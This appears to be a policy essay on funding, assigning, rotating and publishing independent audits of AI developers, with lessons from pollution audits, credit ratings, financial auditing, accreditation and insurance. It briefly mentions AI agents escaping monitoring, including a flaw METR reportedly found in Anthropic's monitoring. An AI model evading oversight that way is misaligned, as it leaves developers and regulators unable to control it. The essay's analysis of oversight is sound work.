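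Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms and changed nothing. National rules did not come until August 2025, when India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) called for the random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list among an auditor's tasks audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under audit. If officials read that clause broadly, companies could keep choosing their own auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

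### Who could pay AI auditors

AI developers usually hire their own auditors, and they are about to hire more. AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The main alternatives would have someone else hire the auditors, but each creates its own conflict of interest.

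| Option | Who collects the money | Who picks the auditor | Who sets the fee | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy | Government | A lottery among qualified firms | The body that runs the lottery | Officials decide which firms may enter |
| Government testing body | Government, through taxes | Government uses its own staff | Legislature, through the budget | Ministers may want to protect or punish a developer |
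| Philanthropy | The auditor, from donors | The auditor offers, and the developer lets it in | Donors and the auditor | Donors influence what the auditor studies |
| Industry fund | A nonprofit, from developers | The nonprofit | The nonprofit | Developers can stop contributing |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, through premiums | Insurer | Insurer | The insurer wants to keep the developer's custom |

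### A levy with assigned auditors

The government could copy Gujarat's permanent scheme most closely by charging every large developer a levy and using a lottery to match each developer with an audit firm. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar system in which a federal body would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits, using money from an industry fee.

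The proposed fee is voluntary, but it should be compulsory. A developer that expected a bad report could opt out, and the clearinghouse would lose that developer's share of its budget. With only a handful of developers paying, the clearinghouse would have almost as much reason as a private auditor to keep each of them happy.

Even then, a developer could lobby to have an assigned auditor removed from the lottery. If the other numbers in the worked example stay the same, the auditor would still do better to report the fault as long as the lobbying added less than 10 percentage points to its risk of losing $10 million in future work. The body running the lottery could keep the added risk that low by removing firms only for stated reasons and letting them appeal.

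Developers would object that a lottery might send them an incompetent auditor. The researchers in Gujarat assigned plants only to certified firms, in proportion to the number of certified teams each firm had. An AI lottery could include only firms with the skills for the particular audit, and it would have to exclude those with conflicts of interest, such as Accenture when the client is Anthropic. That might leave two or three firms. Even a draw between two would stop a developer from picking the more lenient one, though it wouldn't help if both were lenient. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's systems, as they certainly would with AI developers.

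An auditor with guaranteed work might also become careless. Paying auditors for accuracy might prevent this, and some AI findings would be easier to recheck than pollution readings. The water leaving a factory changes from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test. That team could repeat a fifth of the original tests, and the auditor would earn less if the results differed by more than chance would explain.

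Backchecks can't settle whether a safeguard is good enough, since two competent auditors may disagree. Bonuses should therefore reward only reproducible results, and they should be small. A large bonus would encourage auditors to spend their time on the work the second team was likely to repeat.

### How large the levy would be

There is no standard price for a full audit of a major AI developer, so any estimate has to draw on other fields. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that a company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their spending figures, this would be $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, which they say is roughly what large listed American companies pay for financial audits.

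Suppose six developers each need an audit costing $30 million a year, the middle of that range, and second teams repeat 20% of the work at the same price. The levy would have to raise $216 million a year, or $72 million if each audit cost $10 million and $360 million if each cost $50 million. The number of developers, the price of an audit and the cost of repeating part of it are all assumptions.

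Staffing suggests that the lower figure is more realistic at first. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI amounts to two person-years of work, which would cost $1 million at an assumed $500,000 per person-year, excluding computing. Even with ten times as many people, an audit of the whole company would cost about $10 million in staff, though computing could add a lot to this.

Cost is therefore a weak objection for companies of this size. Anthropic's planned investment in its evaluation work with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, nearly as much as the middle estimate for all six developers combined. The cost would be a greater burden for a small developer, which is a good reason to charge a percentage and exempt companies below a certain size.

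Deciding what to charge the percentage on would be harder. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company has little capital spending, so the levy would have to count rented computing too. Otherwise two companies training similar models could pay very different amounts.

Whether the money would be well spent is much less certain. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that, for each plant, Gujarat's reforms cost $1,300 and brought $7,300 in benefits, but the estimate relied on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much harm an accurate AI audit report would prevent.

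### Why credit ratings never had a lottery

The United States came close to assigning assessors in a much larger market. After the 2008 financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a public body choose which agency rated each new structured-finance product, a security backed by a pool of loans such as mortgages. Banks could then no longer have shopped for a high rating. The 2010 financial reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, included a version of his proposal. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea and then adopt it, unless the SEC "determines an alternative system would better serve the public interest", as quoted in *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* by the law firm Chapman and Cutler.

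The SEC's staff published their study in December 2012, about five months late. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, they compared three options: the SEC could assign agencies, change an existing programme that lets other agencies see the information behind a rating, or change how agencies are paid. The staff recommended none of these and called for more research (Inside Mortgage Finance, *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study*, 2012). The only next step they proposed was a roundtable. The SEC never created the assignment system. By 2024 the three largest agencies still issued about 95% of outstanding ratings, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

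Lobbying may explain this. The SEC's file, *Comments on Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study*, records meetings with Moody's, Fitch and two smaller rating agencies, as well as with Franken. But JD Supra reports that the agencies sent only six of the 32 comment letters, while investors, academics, trade groups and others sent the rest.

The wording of the law probably mattered as much, because it let the SEC keep looking for a better alternative without ever having to adopt one. If the SEC had assigned the agencies itself, it would also have had to decide which were good enough to rate which products. It could then expect some of the blame if an assigned agency made a disastrous mistake, a risk it did not face when the banks chose.

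Gujarat's reform took years and lost its backchecks, even though a court had already made audits compulsory, everyone involved was unhappy with them, and one of the regulator's senior officials helped lead the study. Legislators who want assigned AI auditors should therefore set a date for the lottery to begin unless the regulator has put a specified alternative in place by then. They should also act soon. In 2010 the rating agencies had decades of business to defend, whereas most AI auditors are small and some have never charged a developer. That will change once Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028 and firms start to depend on winning developers as clients.

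### Government testing

A tax-funded tester has no client to lose, so an unhappy developer can hurt it only through politics. Suppose the $10 million at stake in the worked example is part of the tester's annual budget. If reporting a fault adds 5 percentage points to the chance that ministers cut that money, the expected cost is $500,000, and reporting is still cheaper than hiding the fault. If the developer has powerful friends and the added chance is 15 points, the expected cost is $1.5 million, and the tester has a reason to keep quiet. Its staff don't personally lose that money, so they should be more willing to report faults than the owners of a private firm, but they may lose their jobs.

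Governments may also want to influence a result, either to help a national company beat its foreign rivals or to punish a company whose executives have criticised them. The Federation of American Scientists fears that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence, which is partly why it wants private auditors to do the testing. But officials can still keep the power to overrule auditors. Under India's national rules, a government officer's report prevails over an auditor's if the two conflict.

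If software assigned auditors by lottery, no official could send a friendly auditor to a favoured company. Officials would still control the list of firms in the draw, so they should have to publish it and their reasons for leaving any firm off.

Governments also struggle to pay AI specialists what developers offer. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory under the Commerce Department that could recruit from the same pool as industry. This might solve the hiring problem, but it would be awkward for a department that promotes American business to oversee a body that may have to criticise American companies.

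A government tester with limited staff might do the most good by checking private auditors. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did backchecks never audited the same class of factory themselves, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked. The British and American institutes could similarly repeat a sample amounting to a fifth of each private audit and leave the rest to audit firms. The institutes already have the access and much of the expertise.

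### Donors and industry funds

Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent testing so far, which removes the developer's fee but leaves the developer in control of access. In the worked example, if a nonprofit's only stake in the relationship is future access, which it values at $2 million, reporting a fault costs it $600,000 and hiding the fault costs it $1 million. If it values access at more than about $3.3 million, reporting costs more than hiding. An evaluator whose whole research programme depends on unreleased models could easily value access that highly.

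Donors can also have conflicts of interest. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI companies' employees, according to The Decoder. Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may well be sincere critics of their employers, but their savings may also depend on their employers' shares. AVERI promotes audits more than it performs them, so any conflict matters less than it would at an organisation that tests models.

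The larger problem is that donations are too small. AVERI's $7.5 million would cover about two weeks of the $216 million annual levy, and Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable as well as too small to support the field. Donations are still a good way to pay for work that no official scheme would commission, such as testing whether assigned auditors do their job well.

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund. Developers would pay into it, and an independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors, with advice from industry and civil society. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, provide the initial money. The fund's main attraction is that developers could set it up without waiting for a legislature.

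The fund's weakness is that developers could also stop paying into it. Suppose a critical report makes a developer threaten to leave, and the fund's managers quietly become less likely to hire the firm that wrote it. If that raises the firm's risk of losing $10 million in work by 12 percentage points, reporting has an expected cost of $1.2 million, and the firm would again hide the fault. The fund could guard against this by having developers commit contributions five years in advance, with no refunds after a bad report. It should also choose assessors by lottery, so that its managers cannot favour particular firms.

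### Compulsory insurance

If insurers paid for audits, the payer would lose money when an auditor missed a fault. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals under which developers would choose and pay licensed private verifiers. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own capital when judging a developer's safety. An insurer deciding whether to sell a policy wants to know about faults, so an assessor it hired could report one without risking future work, and the auditor in the worked example would lose nothing by reporting.

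Insurers have carried out safety inspections in other dangerous industries. American Nuclear Insurers sent its own engineers to inspect power plants and recommend improvements, according to an essay on AI liability by aashishreddy. A post published by LawAI, written by someone who works for an AI insurer, uses fire insurance to explain why insurers would encourage safety work. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for doing so. A company that insures the whole street benefits from that added protection, so it has more reason to encourage fireproofing.

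The incentive weakens if developers can choose among insurers, because an insurer might then drop a strict assessor to keep a valuable customer. If that raised the assessor's risk of losing $10 million in work by more than 10 percentage points, hiding the fault would again cost the assessor less than reporting it. A single pool of insurers for all large developers would prevent this, but it would have no competitor to keep premiums down.

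Some insurers would also prefer not to inspect their clients. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that an insurer that finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it may face a claim itself. Clients resist inspection too, because they fear the insurer will use what it learns to dispute a later claim. A law requiring insurance would therefore have to require the assessment as well.

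The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence* describes a new company, AIUC, that sets technical standards for AI agents, arranges audits against them and provides insurance. Having to pay claims gives AIUC a reason to audit carefully. But a young company needs customers now, while claims may come years later, so it could be tempted to set a standard that most applicants can pass.

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Insurers have little experience from which to calculate premiums. According to another LawAI post, cyber insurers had a similar problem because most companies kept attacks secret. The first policies therefore mainly covered data breaches,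 which state laws required companies to report. Compulsory reporting of AI incidents would help insurers in the same way, but only with harms that happen often enough to provide useful data.

Rare catastrophes are the hardest case. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover and a model failure could cause $100 billion of damage. An audit that lowered the yearly chance of that failure by 0.1 percentage points would save society an expected $100 million a year. It would save the insurer only $1 million, because its payout is capped at $1 billion. The insurer would therefore not spend $10 million on such an audit, although the audit would save society ten times its price each year.

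A government could promise to pay losses above the insurers' limit. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* discusses a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the law that governs compensation for American nuclear accidents. A backstop would help victims and might persuade insurers to return to the market, but it would not give insurers any more reason to prevent the largest losses, because taxpayers would bear them.

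AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds instead. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular interest from the developer, but they would lose the money if a defined disaster occurred. Regulators could require developers to issue a minimum amount. Bondholders would care about larger losses than an ordinary insurer does, but only up to the value of the bonds. They would also care only about disasters that fit the definition, and AI could cause harms that nobody thought to include.

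Insurance is better suited to ordinary losses than to catastrophic ones. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, says that false search results cost it $24 million in sales, and it has sued Google for $110 million. An insurer can price a claim of that size and has good reason to hire an auditor who will find the fault before it leads to a claim. If a model could help someone make a weapon, most of the possible loss would fall outside any policy, so the auditor who looks for that danger should be assigned by lottery and paid from a levy.

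## Rotating audit firms and lead auditors

A lottery stops a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, but even a strict auditor may become lenient after years with the same developer. Rotation limits how long an auditor can stay by requiring a change after a fixed term. Some financial regulators require companies to change their audit firm, but many more require only that the firm replace the partner who leads the audit. An audit firm can also keep the same lead auditor and send different people on the visits.

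A new lead auditor has no friendships with the client's managers and may notice problems that earlier auditors had stopped seeing. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. But the audit firm still wants to keep the client, and only changing firms removes that incentive. In college accreditation, new volunteers visit for each review, but a college can keep the same accreditor indefinitely.

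### What a fixed end date changes

In the earlier example, hiding a fault had an expected cost of $1 million, and reporting it made the auditor 30 percentage points more likely to lose the client's future business. Suppose the client's business is worth $2 million a year and the law sets a date when the auditor must leave.

| Years left after this one | Value of future business | Expected cost of reporting | Self-interested choice |
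|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10m | $3m | Hide |
| 2 | $4m | $1.2m | Hide |
| 1 | $2m | $0.6m | Report |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | Report |

A ten-year limit would change this firm's choice only in its last two years, while a three-year limit would change it in two years out of three. Even then, a firm that hoped to sell consulting work to the developer afterwards would have a reason to please the developer in its final year as auditor.

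The next auditor may also discover what the last one hid. As in the earlier example, a 20% chance of detection would make the firm report the fault, even with five years left.

On the other hand, a new auditor knows less about the developer and could easily miss a flaw as obscure as the one METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. An outgoing auditor may also stop trying, since it has nothing more to gain from the client.

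### Firm rotation in Italy and the European Union

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) describes a system in which a company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta expected auditors who still hoped for another term to be more lenient, and found that auditors did become more conservative in the third and last term, for example by making companies recognise losses sooner. Investors' reactions to reported profits suggested that they also trusted the accounts more in that term.

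Cameran, Francis and colleagues concluded in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* that Italy's experience does not support mandatory rotation. Newly appointed audit firms charged 16% less than normal in their first year but worked 17% more hours, so they earned roughly 28% less per hour. They later charged enough above normal to more than recover the discount. Audited profits were less reliable in a firm's first three years with a client than in later years.

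Both studies found better results late in a firm's tenure, so they are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Rotation may have caused the improvement, if auditors became stricter because they could not be reappointed. But the auditors may simply have learned how the company worked, in which case rotation means losing that knowledge every nine years. Comparing the ninth year of an Italian audit with the ninth year of one that had no end date would help to separate the explanations.

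The first-year discount is a problem in either case. A firm that starts at a loss has to keep the client long enough to recover the loss, so rotation can make the firm more dependent on the client in the early years. A fixed fee, like the one in Gujarat, would prevent this.

The EU adopted audit firm rotation in 2014. Listed companies and other "public-interest entities" must normally change firms after ten years, though countries may allow 20 if the company invites public bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) examined "key audit matters", the issues that auditors must report as the most significant in an audit, at 1,542 companies in 29 European countries from 2018 to 2022. After a change of firm, 37% of these matters were new. After a change of partner, 22% were new, compared with 19% when neither changed.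 After adjustment for differences between companies and auditors, changing the firm added about 18 percentage points and changing the partner about three.

After a change of audit firm, reports gained about one issue and lost about one on average. This didn't necessarily make them better. The company may have fixed the lost issue, or the new firm may have missed it. EU law requires the outgoing firm to share relevant information with its successor, which should reduce such oversights but may also pass on the old firm's assumptions.

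### Changing only the lead auditor

US rules require the lead partner to leave a client's audit after five years and stay away for five more. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential records from the US audit regulator on 3,333 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014. The records included 3,852 partner changes, 62% of them compulsory. On average, audit quality did not decline during a partner's five years, and there was little sign that a new partner improved it. The study probably had enough data to find an effect, since its tests could have detected yearly changes in one accounting measure as small as 0.07% of a company's assets.

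Companies did announce corrections to earlier accounts more often in the two years after a change of partner, which fits the idea that a new partner brings fresh eyes. Audit hours rose and fees fell in a new partner's first year, and both trends then reversed. At large clients, the next partner seems to have "shadowed" the current one before taking over. This makes the change smoother, but it gives the new partner a year to absorb the old one's view of the client.

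Gipper and colleagues also studied 431 changes of audit firm. In the first year, new firms were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls, but the regulator's inspectors were also more likely to find fault with the new firms' work. Companies that change audit firms may already have been in trouble, which could explain some of these results. The published version of the study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, adds that changes in quality were more likely when several members of an audit team started at a new client together.

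Evidence from China shows how companies can get around partner rotation. Partners there could return to a client after two years, and *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that some did. Companies were more likely to get their old partner back if the replacement had just demanded larger corrections to their accounts, and returning partners tended to treat these clients more favourably. Partners also have less reason to fear exposure when their successor is a friend, and CUHK Business School raises the concern that close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors in China make rotation less effective.

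### Why the studies disagree

Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so researchers use substitutes such as unusual accounting adjustments, later corrections or the topics in an audit report. A new firm could change the topics without making the accounts more accurate. Differences in these measures may explain why research on Italy, which added partner rotation in 2006, finds that the partner rule improved audits and that changing firms brought no extra benefit, while Federsel finds nearly the opposite across Europe.

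Auditors also work under different constraints in different countries. American auditors face regular inspections and a serious risk of lawsuits. Every partner in the American study already had a five-year limit, so it can't show how partners would behave after 15 years. In his review of earlier research, Federsel cites a Chinese study that found better audits just before and just after a change of partner, and a Taiwanese one that found no effect. Some studies also mix compulsory changes with voluntary ones, which may happen because a company has quarrelled with its auditor.

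Together, these studies suggest that changing the firm has a larger effect on what auditors examine than changing the lead auditor, but it also costs more and makes mistakes more likely at first. None of them establishes that firm rotation makes audits better overall.

### South Africa adopts firm rotation and loses it

South Africa's audit regulator had strong reasons to worry that auditors were too familiar with their clients. Some firms had audited the same company for 80 to 114 years, and the finance chiefs who influenced the choice of auditor often came from the same few audit firms. In 2017 the regulator announced that, from April 2023, a firm could audit the same company for at most ten years in a row and would then have to wait five years before returning.

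The rule lasted two months before the Supreme Court of Appeal set it aside in *East Rand Member District of Chartered Accountants v Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors* (2023), because the law let the regulator prescribe professional standards but not restrict which firm a company could appoint. The court did not decide whether rotation works. *A lost opportunity to reaffirm and strengthen the powers of the audit profession watchdog* (Kgwete, 2026) criticises the judgment. The lesson for AI is that legislators who want rotation should give the regulator explicit power to require it.

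By the time of the ruling, 91% of listed entities had already changed firms, according to CFO South Africa's *No more MAFR!*, so South Africa got one round of rotation but no lasting rule. Duboisée de Ricquebourg and Maroun (2023), in *How do auditor rotations affect key audit matters?*, found that key audit matters there changed when a company changed its audit firm but not when it changed only the partner, as Federsel found in Europe.

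The regulator had also hoped to help smaller firms compete with the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). McGregor and Malambe (2025), in *Empirical evidence of the effect of mandatory audit firm rotation*, found 57 changes of auditor among the 100 largest listed companies, only three of which were from a Big Four firm to a medium-sized one. Banks had even less choice, because only three of the Big Four had long experience of auditing listed banks. A bank leaving one of those three had two experienced replacements, or only one if the law excluded the other for already doing the bank's bookkeeping. The result was similar in Europe, where 72% of the changes in Federsel's study were between Big Four firms. Thomadakis (2025), in *A decade of EU audit reform*, reports that the EU market remains concentrated and that the number of auditors has fallen.

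### Colleges that choose when to leave

Since 2020, American colleges have been free to choose an accreditor outside their region. This differs from rotation because the college decides whether and when to leave, so an accreditor risks losing members if it is strict and may gain them if it is lenient. Under rotation, every college would leave its accreditor on a date set in advance, whatever the accreditor had decided about it.

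Fairly few colleges have switched accreditors so far, but the freedom to switch could still do harm, because an accreditor can soften a decision when a college threatens to leave, even if the college stays. It would be more useful to know whether colleges under sanction switched more often than others, and whether their new accreditors dropped the complaint.

In 2022 Florida passed a law requiring its public colleges to change accreditors, after their existing one had questioned possible political interference at two state universities. A rotation rule can therefore be used to punish an assessor. This risk is lower if legislators set the term before any dispute begins and apply it to every assessor.

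Some early changes should be allowed, because some auditors do poor work. In the American study, unexplained early changes of partner tended to follow years with more accounting errors and inspection findings, which suggests that audit firms were removing weak partners. An AI developer should be able to request an early change, but a regulator should decide, and the outgoing auditor should be free to publish its own account of the dispute.

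### Five developers and six audit firms

South Africa's banks had few experienced auditors to choose from, and AI developers could have fewer. Suppose five developers each need a full audit, and only six firms can do one, each with room for one client. Terms last five years, and one term ends each year.

| End of year | Developer | Outgoing firm | Only eligible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Firm 1 | Firm 6 |
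| 2 | B | Firm 2 | Firm 1 |
| 3 | C | Firm 3 | Firm 2 |
| 4 | D | Firm 4 | Firm 3 |
| 5 | E | Firm 5 | Firm 4 |

At the end of the first year, Firm 1 has to leave Developer A and Firms 2 to 5 are busy, so A must hire Firm 6. If Firm 6 has a conflict of interest, such as a large consulting contract with A, no firm can audit A. If every firm had a 20% chance of a conflict with any given developer, at least one of the five changes would fail about 67% of the time. A seventh firm would reduce that to about 18% of the time.

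Choosing the new auditor by lottery doesn't help when only one other firm is eligible. That firm could also charge whatever it liked unless someone else set the fee. Worse, a developer that wanted to keep its current auditor could disqualify the other firm by hiring it for other work. The rules should therefore bar developers from buying other services from any qualified audit firm in the two years before a change of auditor.

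Demands for exclusivity would make the shortage worse. An auditor learns how a developer trains its models, so the developer might ask it not to work for competitors for two years afterwards. In the table, Firm 1 leaves Developer A and starts at Developer B a year later. A two-year ban would rule that out and leave B with no auditor, even if nobody had a conflict of interest. A better rule would bar the individuals who saw A's secrets from working on B, and let the rest of the firm take the job.

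### Ways to ease the shortage

Letting each firm take two clients would help most. In the table, all five of the other firms could then take on Developer A when its first term ended. But with only five developers to share, most firms would still have at most one client, and would lose all their audit income if they lost that client. METR examined four developers for a single report, so having two clients is compatible with current practice, at least for narrower work. Full audits of two developers would need far more staff than METR or Apollo has now.

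Changing only the lead auditor doesn't require another firm, but the American and European evidence suggests that it achieves less than changing firms. At an evaluator with 35 employees, the new lead is probably a friend of the old one. Replacing both the lead and the person who reviews the lead's work should make audits more independent. Gipper and colleagues found that companies were more likely to announce corrections to old accounts in the first year after both had changed.

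In a joint audit, two firms examine the same developer and leave at different times, so one always knows the systems. South Africa's rule would have staggered the departures by giving the second of two long-serving joint auditors an extra two years. But joint audits need more capacity. Five developers would need ten appointments. Six firms taking up to two clients each could fill twelve, which would leave two places, so a developer replacing an auditor would have at most two firms to choose from.

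Overlapping terms would use the spare firm's idle year. Firm 6 could spend several months at Developer A before Firm 1 left, which would reduce first-year mistakes and reveal any conflict in time to deal with it. To avoid adopting Firm 1's opinions, Firm 6 should write its own list of the main risks before reading Firm 1's. It should then rerun a sample of Firm 1's tests on stored copies of the models, which would give Firm 1 a reason to be careful from the start.

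Compulsory firm rotation would be premature for AI because so few firms are qualified. Changing the lead auditor and reviewer every two or three years is practical now, and a second firm could repeat part of the work. Legislators could schedule firm rotation to begin once there are, say, three more qualified firms than developers that need them. The term should then be much shorter than the ten years the EU allows auditors of very large online platforms, because an AI auditor could spend most of that time hoping to be reappointed.

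## Publishing audit findings, limits and refusals

A second auditor may find a fault that the first one missed, but customers and regulators will learn of it only if someone publishes the findings. A developer that can't choose its auditor may still be able to control the report. It may have good reason to withhold parts of the report, but rarely all of it.

| What an auditor could publish | Example | Who can act on it |
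|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The developer's monitoring does not meet the standard | Regulators, boards and large customers |
| Full findings | An agent can escape monitoring by changing one setting | The developer's engineers, and rivals with the same flaw |
| Evidence | Test results, sample sizes and methods | Researchers who want to check the auditor's reasoning |
| Scope | The auditor examined one training run out of several | Insurers and customers worried about what nobody tested |
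| Fees and ties | The developer paid $2 million, and one team member used to work there | Regulators and journalists who can challenge the choice of auditor |
| Refused requests | The developer withheld its alert records | A regulator that can demand the records |

An auditor can usually publish an audit's scope, fees and refusals without revealing how a model works. American listed companies have to disclose what they pay their auditors for the audit and for other services. OpenAI could say what it is paying Apollo, if anything, without helping a rival.

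Evidence is harder to publish, but it is what outsiders most need to judge the auditor. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that if evaluators publish only a judgement, nobody can tell whether they investigated properly, and a developer can more easily get away with using a friendly evaluator. She adds that developers mostly learn about one another's safety work from public documents, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code.

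### What accreditors disclose

Federal regulations set a minimum for what accreditors must disclose. An accreditor that puts a college on probation must tell the public within one business day of telling the college, and the college then has seven business days to tell current and prospective students. If the accreditor refuses or withdraws accreditation, it must release a brief summary of its reasons within 60 days, with any comments from the college. It doesn't have to publish the self-study or the visiting team's report.

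WSCUC, which accredits four-year colleges in the western states, publishes much more. Since June 2012 it has posted its decision letters and team reports shortly after notifying the college. Ithaka S+R collected 491 of these letters to 200 institutions and found that no other accreditor keeps a complete public archive of its decision letters.

The letters contain much that a bare verdict would leave out. In 2019 WSCUC renewed the accreditation of California State University, Los Angeles, for ten years, the longest term it offers, but also told the university to keep improving its graduation and retention rates. Nearly every letter includes a request for some improvement. Of 359 letters with a favourable decision, 104 also required a follow-up visit. Readers can also use the letters to follow a college over time. The Academy of Art University kept its accreditation in 2014 with a formal notice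 of concern, and three years later WSCUC still considered it in danger of failing three of the four main standards.

WSCUC posts letters only for colleges that are accredited or seeking accreditation. Its archive therefore leaves out colleges that have lost accreditation, whose letters would best show whether WSCUC acted in time. A public archive of AI audits should keep reports on withdrawn models and on developers that are no longer audited.

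Other accreditors have disclosed less. For an earlier study, Ithaka S+R chose the southern accreditor because it had the most documents available. Higher Ed Dive reported that most regional accreditors made no historical documents public. Without those records, outsiders might know a college was on probation but would struggle to check whether its accreditor had treated a similar college the same way five years earlier.

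### Whether disclosure changed colleges or students' choices

The earlier study covered colleges that the southern accreditor reviewed from 2012 to 2017. It found no evidence that the accreditor's response to the 2008 law had increased the number of credentials students earned, reduced their debt or improved loan repayment. The accreditor's research director told Higher Ed Dive that default rates and similar measures take years to improve. The evidence on public data was slightly more promising. In 2016 a federal advisory committee began a project that let people compare accreditors by their colleges' results, and Ithaka S+R thought this might be related to better outcomes. Its later work on accreditors' own dashboards and reports found only small gains that soon faded.

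The WSCUC letters are not yet enough to answer the question, because Ithaka S+R did not test whether colleges improved after WSCUC criticised them. Ithaka S+R suggests combining the letters with several years of data on students and finances.

The best evidence on students' choices comes from Hurwitz and Smith's *Student Responsiveness to Earnings Data in the College Scorecard* (2018), which studied where students sent their admissions test scores after the government published what each college's former students earned. Colleges with 10% higher reported earnings received about 2.4% more scores. Data on costs and graduation rates had no detectable effect, and nearly all the response to earnings data came from students at well-resourced high schools.

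Those students could compare colleges on a single number that mattered to them. A long letter about governance is less likely to change where anyone applies. Most people who use a chatbot won't read an audit of it either, but hospitals and insurers employ people who can. Auditors should write for those readers and make results comparable across developers.

### The dispute over editorial control

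In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that the companies still wanted strict control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

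The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that the information that companies most want to protect can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments over redactions.

The companies' replies confirm part of the anonymous sources' account. According to Stan, Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

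Anthropic's right to approve new firms' reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new evaluator may well misunderstand Anthropic's systems, but Anthropic could send corrections or publish a reply without a veto. New firms also have the most reason to give in to Anthropic, because they have no track record and want to be invited back.

OpenAI's position is better, but a company can influence a report without approving it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). They said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions except where they marked a cut. Developers' comments often make a report more accurate, but readers of the final version can't tell which changes corrected mistakes and which were concessions.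 Evaluators should therefore publish the comments too, with any secrets removed.

### The terms evaluators accepted

| Assessment | What the developer could remove or ask to remove | What the evaluator could disclose | Another important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four developers, early 2026 | Non-public information about itself | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant | Developers could leave silently |
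| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them | METR struggled to describe some redactions safely |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions | Restrictions on using employees' statements |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | No published results on internal-only models |

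METR is unusually open about the weaknesses of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The four developers received a draft only a week before publication and had no right to approve the report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But any of them could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of its information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced the project's design and some of METR's judgements.

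The worst of these terms let a developer withdraw without public disclosure. If a fifth developer had taken part, disliked what METR found and left, the public would never have known. An evaluator should at least be free to announce which developers started an assessment and which finished it.

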